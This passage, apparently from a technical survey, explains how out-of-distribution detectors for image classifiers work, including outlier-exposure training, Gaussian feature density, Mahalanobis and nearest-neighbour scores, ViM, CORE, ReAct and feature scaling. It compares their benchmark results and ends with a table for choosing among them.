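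Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *FodFoM*, combine several large pretrained models to make two kinds of fake outlier. For the first kind:

1. An image-captioning model describes each training image, and the class name goes in front of the description.
2. The text encoder of CLIP, a model that links images and text, turns the description into a vector.
3. In each class, the method keeps the 20% or 30% of vectors least like the class average and moves them slightly further away from it.
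4. The image generator Stable Diffusion makes pictures from the results.

For the second kind of fake, an object detector finds the familiar object in a training image and a filter blurs it, leaving only the background. The classifier learns to put all the fakes in an extra class. The out-of-distribution detector then computes S from the logits of the original classes only.

The table gives results for S, in per cent, with ordinary training, VOS and FodFoM in that order.

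| Training set and network | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 31.0 / 33.0 / 8.9 | 92.1 / 93.0 / 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 70.5 / 75.4 / 35.3 | 84.3 / 82.0 / 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 69.4 / 80.5 / 48.0 | 83.6 / 79.0 / 90.6 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 59.9 / 57.9 / 37.7 | 88.2 / 88.1 / 93.1 |

VOS was no better overall than leaving the network unchanged, while FodFoM improved S substantially in every row. FodFoM's ablations use ReAct instead of plain S. On ImageNet-100, blurred backgrounds alone lowered FPR95 from 44.1% to 35.5%, about as much as the generated pictures did (36.3%). The blurred backgrounds are worth trying first because they need only an object detector. On CIFAR-100, the generated pictures helped much more.

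It is less clear what the network learns from the generated images. The step away from the class average is at most 0.00015, which is tiny unless the text vectors are extremely short, and the description still contains the class name. Many of these images may therefore show the familiar class, and the network may partly be learning to tell photographs from generated images.

The usual OOD sets also favour this method because several consist of scenes, which resemble training images with the main object blurred out. Chen and colleagues also tested FodFoM with ReAct on NINCO, the hand-checked set without ImageNet objects. Its FPR95 was 58%, only four points better than that of SSD+, which trains without outliers. VOS had an FPR95 of 87%.

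### Whether outlier training repairs collapse

Training on outlier images can, in principle, undo feature collapse. If an outlier and a dog have the same features, the loss pulls the outlier's score down and the dog's score up. The two images differ in the earlier layers, so training can change the body to move their features apart. The change may not carry over to images unlike the outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues isolated the effect of outlier training on the features. They gave a CIFAR-10 network an extra output that learned to recognise OpenImages outliers, while the class logits learned only from ordinary cross-entropy, so any improvement in detection by softmax confidence had to come from the shared layers. FPR95 fell from 50% to 7% on pictures of classrooms and from 76% to 29% on celebrities' faces, but only from 60% to 59% on CIFAR-100, which is near OOD. On a CIFAR-100 network,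 average FPR95 barely changed, and FPR95 on uniform noise rose from 23% to 98%.

Training on a narrow set of outliers generalises even less. A CIFAR-10 network with the extra output, trained with house numbers as outliers, detected every house number in the test. It missed 96% of the classroom pictures and 77% of CIFAR-100, compared with 53% and 63% for softmax confidence in an ordinary network. A background class should rank inputs the same way as the extra output if training were perfect, but it missed 53% of the classroom pictures and 55% of CIFAR-100. The two methods could differ this much because the house numbers gave the network almost no information about classrooms.

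Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment with a background class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. The network flagged bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

*Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds a loss that makes the outliers' features perpendicular to every row of the last layer's weight matrix W. Their logits then equal the layer's biases, which usually leaves S close to its minimum. This helps detect unseen OOD inputs as long as their features also lie in the directions that W ignores.

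### Recent tests on other kinds of OOD data

The newest comparison is less favourable to energy training than the 2020 results. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks using Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR-10 and a version of the larger ImageNet-21K as the outliers for ImageNet. Their method, RecOE, learns one small set of feature directions for the ID data and another for the outliers, then scores an input by which set better reproduces the input's features. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in per cent.

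| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| S, no outliers | 32.8 / 92.0 | 71.4 / 79.5 |
| Energy-bounded loss | 18.2 / 90.9 | 66.9 / 79.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.8 / 97.5 | 61.9 / 81.6 |
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 19.6 / 95.9 | 49.5 / 88.1 |
| RecOE | 4.4 / 98.7 | 36.3 / 91.1 |

Energy training did worse than Outlier Exposure on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 its AUROC was lower than that of S without outliers. On ImageNet it lowered the FPR95 of S by less than five points. Some of that gain may come from the additional training, because fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 69% to 74%. Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis score, did far better without using any outliers.

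Shen and colleagues also ran RecOE with the ImageNet network frozen, so that only the two sets of directions were trained on the outliers. FPR95 was 46.8%. This setup achieved about 70% of the full method's improvement over S without outliers, so most of the improvement did not require repairing the features.

RecOE's best result was on near-OOD data, with an FPR95 of 41%, compared with 71% for Mahalanobis++. Results like this need checking for overlap between the training outliers and the test data, since near-OOD sets for ImageNet, such as ImageNet-OOD, sometimes come from ImageNet-21K too. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) guards against overlap by taking outliers from the far-OOD group when the test uses near-OOD data, and vice versa. An operator can do something similar by keeping at least one whole kind of expected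 OOD input out of training.

The test should also include familiar classes under changed conditions. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using Outlier Exposure, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. They didn't test the energy-bounded loss. It leaves the class probabilities on outliers unconstrained, so it may reduce accuracy less, but this still has to be measured.

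## Using the features when the logits have lost the signal

A score computed from the features h(x) can detect a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the last layer discards, but not one that earlier layers have removed.

How much the last layer discards depends on the OOD data as well as the network. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BiT, a large ResNet trained on ImageNet. They compared S with the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main ID directions. On pictures of textures, S had an AUROC of 81.1% and the length had 97.7%. On iNaturalist's plants, S did better, with 84.5% against 76.8%. The length ignores which class an input resembles, and that information matters more for plants than for textures.

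Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment showing that the last layer can miss large changes to real images. The experiment changed images heavily while restricting the change in their features to directions that don't affect the logits. The resulting images looked like no familiar class, but the classifier remained confident.

### One Gaussian per class

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, uses the features to detect unfamiliar inputs and the softmax output to detect ambiguous ones:

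1. Train a classifier that has residual connections and spectral normalisation, using ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Pass the training set through it once. For each class c, compute the average feature vector μ_c, the covariance matrix Σ_c and the class's share π_c of the images.
3. For a new input, compute the density q(h) = π_1 N(h; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K), where N is the Gaussian density.
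4. If q(h) is below a threshold set on held-out ID images, treat the epistemic uncertainty as high and disregard the prediction.
5. Otherwise, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty.

The order of the last two steps matters because the entropy of an unfamiliar input can be high or low. The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues prove that one mixture generally can't be optimal for both class probabilities and density, since the first requires predicting labels from features and the second requires fitting the features regardless of their labels.

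A short calculation shows what the density adds to S. Suppose all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. Expanding the squares in the Gaussians gives

log q(h) = log(exp g_1(h) + … + exp g_K(h)) − ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

where each g_c is a linear function of the features, just like a logit. The first term is therefore a logsumexp score. The second falls as the features move away from the origin in any direction, including those that the last layer ignores.

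In the earlier example of last-layer blindness, inputs with features (6, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 50) had the same S. If the third feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every class, and is unrelated to the others, the second input's log density is 50²/2 = 1,250 lower. If its third feature were 0.3 instead of 50, the drop would be only 0.045, but with a standard deviation of 0.05 it would be 18.

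Fitting a separate covariance for each class takes a lot of data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the Wide-ResNet has 640 features, so each covariance matrix has directions with no variance. Inverting the matrix requires adding a small constant to its diagonal. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the thousand matrices would hold 4.2 billion numbers, or about 17 gigabytes in single precision, so a shared covariance is more practical.

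### Dirty-MNIST and choosing what to label

Dirty-MNIST mixes clear handwritten digits with ambiguous ones that have several plausible labels. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on it and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it varied widely on clothing. The feature density of a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation separated digits from clothing but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in a VGG-16 and in LeNet, a small older network.

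They also trained the ResNet-18 on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST. With more data, the feature density rose while the softmax entropy hardly changed. This fits using density to measure epistemic uncertainty, which should fall as data is added, and entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which should stay the same. The result is only suggestive, because each network has its own feature space, and a change in the scale of the features alone would change the density.

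Active learning gives a more practical test. A model starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly chooses which others an expert should label. Choosing ambiguous inputs wastes labels, because they stay ambiguous even when labelled. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones, and added the five most uncertain to the training set at each step. Accuracy reached 70% at 240 labels when they measured uncertainty with the feature density, but never exceeded about 50% with softmax entropy.

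The ResNet-18's feature density did much better than a VGG-16's, and much better than SNGP and DUQ. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble also worked well, but the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, which rises with ambiguity too, did worse. The test did not include S, which ambiguity can also lower.

The pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, which is close to the worst case for softmax entropy. On ordinary MNIST the gap was smaller. Reaching 90% accuracy took 160 labels with the density and 245 with softmax entropy. Disagreement among three networks took 155, but each step required three times as much training.

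### ImageNet against ImageNet-O

Mukhoti and colleagues also compared the density with S on ImageNet networks, using ImageNet-O as the OOD set. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images selected because they fool detectors. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

| Network | Softmax entropy | S | Feature density | Disagreement of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.65 | 53.88 | 59.44 | 55.46 |
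| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.44 | 54.92 | 63.15 | 57.98 |
| VGG-16 | 50.51 | 51.15 | 51.73 | 56.56 |

The density beat S by 5.6 and 8.2 points on the two residual networks and by 0.6 on VGG-16. That fits the idea that a feature score helps only if the body has kept the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. But every detector's result is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even with the ResNet-50's density, a random unfamiliar image outscores a random familiar one 41% of the time, so none of these detectors is reliable for images like these.

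The choice of images may also favour the density, because images picked for fooling a classifier's output are especially hard for scores that use that output.

### Why Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores vary

The Mahalanobis score is a simpler relative of the density. It uses one shared covariance and only the closest class:

M(x) = −min over classes of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The nearest-neighbour score assumes no particular shape for the classes. It is the negative of the distance from h to its k-th nearest training feature, usually after dividing every feature vector by its length.

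How well both scores perform depends heavily on the network. The table gives AUROCs on ImageNet, averaged over five OOD sets, from *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026).

| Network | S | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.7 | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.3 | 51.6 | 76.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 86.8 | 84.0 |
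| Swin-B | 64.2 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.6 | 87.3 | 86.6 |

One cause is variation in the length of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a bell curve of the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the lengths vary strongly across and within classes, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the average feature vector for cats has length 10. A familiar cat whose vector has length 16 is then further from the average than an unfamiliar object whose vector has length 6, if all three vectors point in the same direction.

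Dividing each feature vector by its length first removes this problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiments for CORE, a score described below, this raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 63.6% to 82.5% on ResNet-50 and from 77.2% to 84.1% on ViT-B/16. On Swin-B, where the score already worked without this step, the gain was only 1.4 points.

But length can also be a useful signal, since OOD features are often shorter. Liu and Qin added it back to the nearest-neighbour score as a separate term, which raised AUROC on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 82.4% to 86.4%. They also argue that distance scores need tight ID clusters. The nearest-neighbour score was 2.2 points better than S on their CIFAR-10 network, where the clusters were tight, and 1.5 points worse on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where they were looser.

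The inverse covariance also causes trouble because it magnifies the directions in which familiar features vary least, so small errors in those variances have a large effect on the score. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a single direction held 55% of the variance of a CIFAR-10 network's features. The plain Mahalanobis score averaged 67.9% there, compared with 88.0% for S.

Nearest-neighbour scores have a different weakness, called hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, a few training points can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so unfamiliar inputs look close to the training data. Yang and colleagues blame hubness for an AUROC of 44.8% on ViT-B/16 with 1% of the training images. The AUROC was 37.0% with 10% of the images and 77.8% with all of them. The number of training images also matters. With about 13 per class, for example, the k-th neighbour may belong to a different class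 from the input.

Published figures for the same architecture can differ widely. For nearest neighbours on ViT-B/16, Liu and Qin report 91.4% and Kim and colleagues report 84.0% on the same five OOD sets, probably with different weights. Searching the training features also takes time and memory. Liu and Qin report that it raised the time per ImageNet image from 6.9 to 10.3 milliseconds, and Yang and colleagues put the stored features at about 10 gigabytes.

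### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, keeps S and subtracts a penalty for features outside the main ID directions. It takes four steps:

1. Measure all features from the point where the logits are zero, or as near zero as possible.
2. Find the D directions that account for most of the training features. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others.
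3. Let r(x) be the length of the part of the features outside those directions, and let α be the average largest logit on training images divided by their average r.
4. Score each input by S(x) − α r(x).

The original version treats αr as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class and uses that class's softmax probability, which ranks inputs the same way as S − αr. α is the average largest logit divided by the average r, which puts S and αr on the same scale. If those averages are 10 and 4, α is 2.5. A familiar image with an S of 10.2 and an r of 4 then scores 10.2 − 2.5 × 4 = 0.2, while an unfamiliar one with the same S and an r of 6 scores −4.8.

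These are the AUROCs on BiT, in per cent.

| OOD set | S | r alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 91.54 |
| Textures | 81.09 | 97.66 | 98.92 |
| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 89.30 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 83.87 |

ViM beat both of its parts on every set. Its gain over S was smallest on iNaturalist, which also had the smallest average r (4.65, compared with 8.16 for Textures). Wang and colleagues note that the quality of the original features limits the method, as it must for any score of this kind.

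Later tests found a smaller advantage for ViM. On Liu and Qin's ImageNet ResNet-50, ViM averaged 84.4% and S averaged 84.0%. ViM was 9 points better on Textures but 6.5 points worse on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set. The original test used four sets, and r is most useful on two of them, Textures and ImageNet-O.

### CORE

ViM measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the usual directions but not which way that part points. CORE, which Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the direction. Let w be the row of W for the predicted class. CORE removes the part of the features along w and keeps the rest:

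h⊥ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For each class, CORE averages h⊥ over some training images to get a typical direction. The membership score of a new input is the cosine of the angle between its h⊥ and the typical direction of its predicted class. CORE then rescales S and the membership score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on in-distribution data, and adds them.

Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the typical direction for the first class is (0, 0, 1). Inputs with features (6, 1, 3) and (6, 1, −3) have the same logits. Their third features also have the same magnitude, so ViM can't separate them if its main directions are the first two coordinate axes. Their membership scores, however, are 0.95 and −0.95.

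Yang and colleagues tested CORE on five networks, each with eight OOD sets. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Training set and network | S | Membership alone | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |

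The combination did better than either part alone on every network, lowering average FPR95 from 66.3% for S to 59.2%. The ImageNet results used only about 13 training images per class, and using all the training images added less than a point. The typical directions for ImageNet take up 8 megabytes.

CORE can still perform worse than S on near OOD. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for S. But on Swin-B, it gained 4 points on SSB-hard and 6.5 on NINCO.

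Yang and colleagues go too far when they argue that the two scores fail almost independently because they use perpendicular parts of the features. The component h⊥ is perpendicular only to the predicted class's row of W, so it can still contribute to the other classes' logits and thus affects S as well. Perpendicular components can also be statistically related. The measured correlations between the two scores, 0.30 and 0.40, are nonzero but low enough for the sum to help.

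### Energy-Aware NECO

Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO*, apply a similar combination to each pixel of a road scene. The paper appeared in May 2026. Its geometric part is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the main ID directions:

NECO(x) = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖

Here μ is the average ID feature vector and P projects onto the main directions. The combined score is 0.6 × NECO + 0.4 × S, where both terms are first rescaled using ID data.

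NECO misses an unfamiliar object whose features stay within the main directions, because the ratio is then close to 1 however short the feature vector is. The object's logits may still be unusually low, in which case S can detect it.

On a small set of driving scenes with labelled unfamiliar objects, the combination had an AUROC of 85.4%, compared with 82.8% for NECO alone, 81.7% for S and 81.2% for the entropy of an ensemble. But when the threshold was set to catch 98% of the unfamiliar pixels, the ensemble raised fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that S gives some difficult familiar pixels very abnormal values. They chose the weight of 0.6 because it worked well in practice, and they tested on only one dataset, so the gain of 2.6 points over NECO may be smaller on other datasets.

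### Clipping large activations

Other methods alter the features before the last layer and then compute S as usual. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed in *ReAct* that OOD images often produce very large values in a few features of a ResNet-50. They replace each feature h_i with min(h_i, c), where c is the 90th percentile of ID activations.

Suppose the predicted class has a weight of 2 on each of four features. A familiar image with features (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) has a logit of 7.2, and an unfamiliar one with features (4, 0, 0, 0) has a logit of 8. Clipping each feature at 1 leaves the first logit unchanged and lowers the second to 2.

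On ImageNet, clipping lowered the FPR95 of S from 58.4% to 31.4%. The cut-off matters, since clipping at the 65th percentile raised FPR95 to 74.6%. Sun and colleagues chose their cut-off using images of random noise, so they needed no real OOD data. Classifying with the clipped features would lower accuracy by about a point, but the classifier can keep using the original features.

How much clipping helps depends on the spikes. On CIFAR-10, it lowered FPR95 by less than three points. Wang and colleagues found that clipping reduced the AUROC of S on RepVGG, another convolutional network, from 76.4% to 49.1%.

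### Rescaling the features

SCALE, a related method from 2024, multiplies all of an input's features by exp(r), where r is the sum of the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. The factor is larger when the activation is spread over many features. For example, if the denominator includes only the largest feature, features (4, 3, 2, 1) give r = 2.5 and a factor of 12.2, while (9, 1, 0, 0) give r = 1.1 and a factor of 3.0.

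This works for networks that end in ReLU, where no feature is negative. In transformers, negative features cancel positive ones in the sums, so r is no longer meaningful. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed computing r from absolute values and subtracting a penalty λA for evidence against the predicted class.

To get A, they multiply each feature by the predicted class's weight for that feature, then divide the total size of the negative products by the total size of all the products. An input with products 6, 3 and −1 and an input with products 14 and −6 both have a logit of 8, but A is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. OOD inputs tend to have a higher A. The table gives AUROCs for the same networks and OOD sets as the Mahalanobis table above.

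| Network | S | ReAct | SCALE | Anti-coherence scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
| Swin-B | 64.2 | 81.5 | 63.6 | 83.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.6 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 86.3 |

The new method improved S on all ten ImageNet networks in the paper and lowered average FPR95 from 72.1% to 52.8%. It needs no training data, but the user still has to choose λ and how many features count as large. The Mahalanobis score is still better by one to four points on the last three networks in the table. Kim and colleagues report that their method did worse than several simpler ones on CIFAR-100.

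They prove a lemma about what S becomes after such scaling. Leave out the constants added to the logits, and let m be the largest logit, which must be positive and unique. With every logit multiplied by exp(r),

S = exp(r) m + log(1 + the sum over the other classes of exp(exp(r)(f_k − m)))

Each f_k − m is negative, so as r grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero. The largest logit's share of S therefore rises towards 100%. For the logits 3, 2 and −1, the share is 90% without scaling and more than 99.999% with a factor of 12.2. On ResNet-50, the average share rose from 97.6% to 100.0% for familiar images and from 92.3% to 99.9% for unfamiliar ones.

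After scaling, S is nearly exp(r) times the largest unscaled logit. Using the same factor for every input would act like a low temperature and hardly change the ranking of inputs. Here the factor differs between inputs, so the improvement comes from r, not from summing the exponentials.

### Choosing a remedy

The diagnostic checks described earlier show whether the features still separate the expected OOD inputs from familiar ones. If the features do, the choice of feature-based method depends mainly on the available data and the type of network.

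| Situation | Try first | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training data, network ending in ReLU | ReAct or anti-coherence scaling | Held-out ID images for the threshold and cut-off | Little gain on small images |
| No training data, transformer | Anti-coherence scaling | Held-out ID images, and some OOD images for tuning | May trail distance scores |
| A few labelled images per class | CORE | About 13 images per class | Can lose to S on near OOD |
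| Full training set, OOD inputs from another domain | Mahalanobis score on features divided by length, or ViM | Enough images to estimate the covariance | Weak on new classes that resemble familiar ones |
| Many ambiguous familiar inputs | Feature density with softmax entropy | Several times as many images per class as features, or a shared covariance | Fails if the features have collapsed |
| No score on the final features works | An earlier layer or another network's features, then retraining | Labelled ID images | The new features may miss other kinds of OOD input |

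The methods in the first four rows take almost no extra computation, so an operator can compare several of them with S on the same held-out images in an afternoon. The comparison should include the simple synthetic images described earlier.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute as one network, and on ordinary benchmarks it often improves detection only slightly. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports an average of 88.3% on CIFAR-10 for five networks and 88.0% for S on one network. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a single network's feature density matched five networks at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

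An ensemble is easier to justify when a single network's features have failed. On VGG-16, disagreement among three networks beat feature density by five points on ImageNet-O, presumably because separately trained networks lose different information. An ensemble also makes sense when the detector must catch nearly every unfamiliar input, as in the driving scenes, or when its higher classification accuracy would justify using one anyway. On CIFAR-100, five networks classified 82.8% of the images correctly, compared with 80.3% for one.
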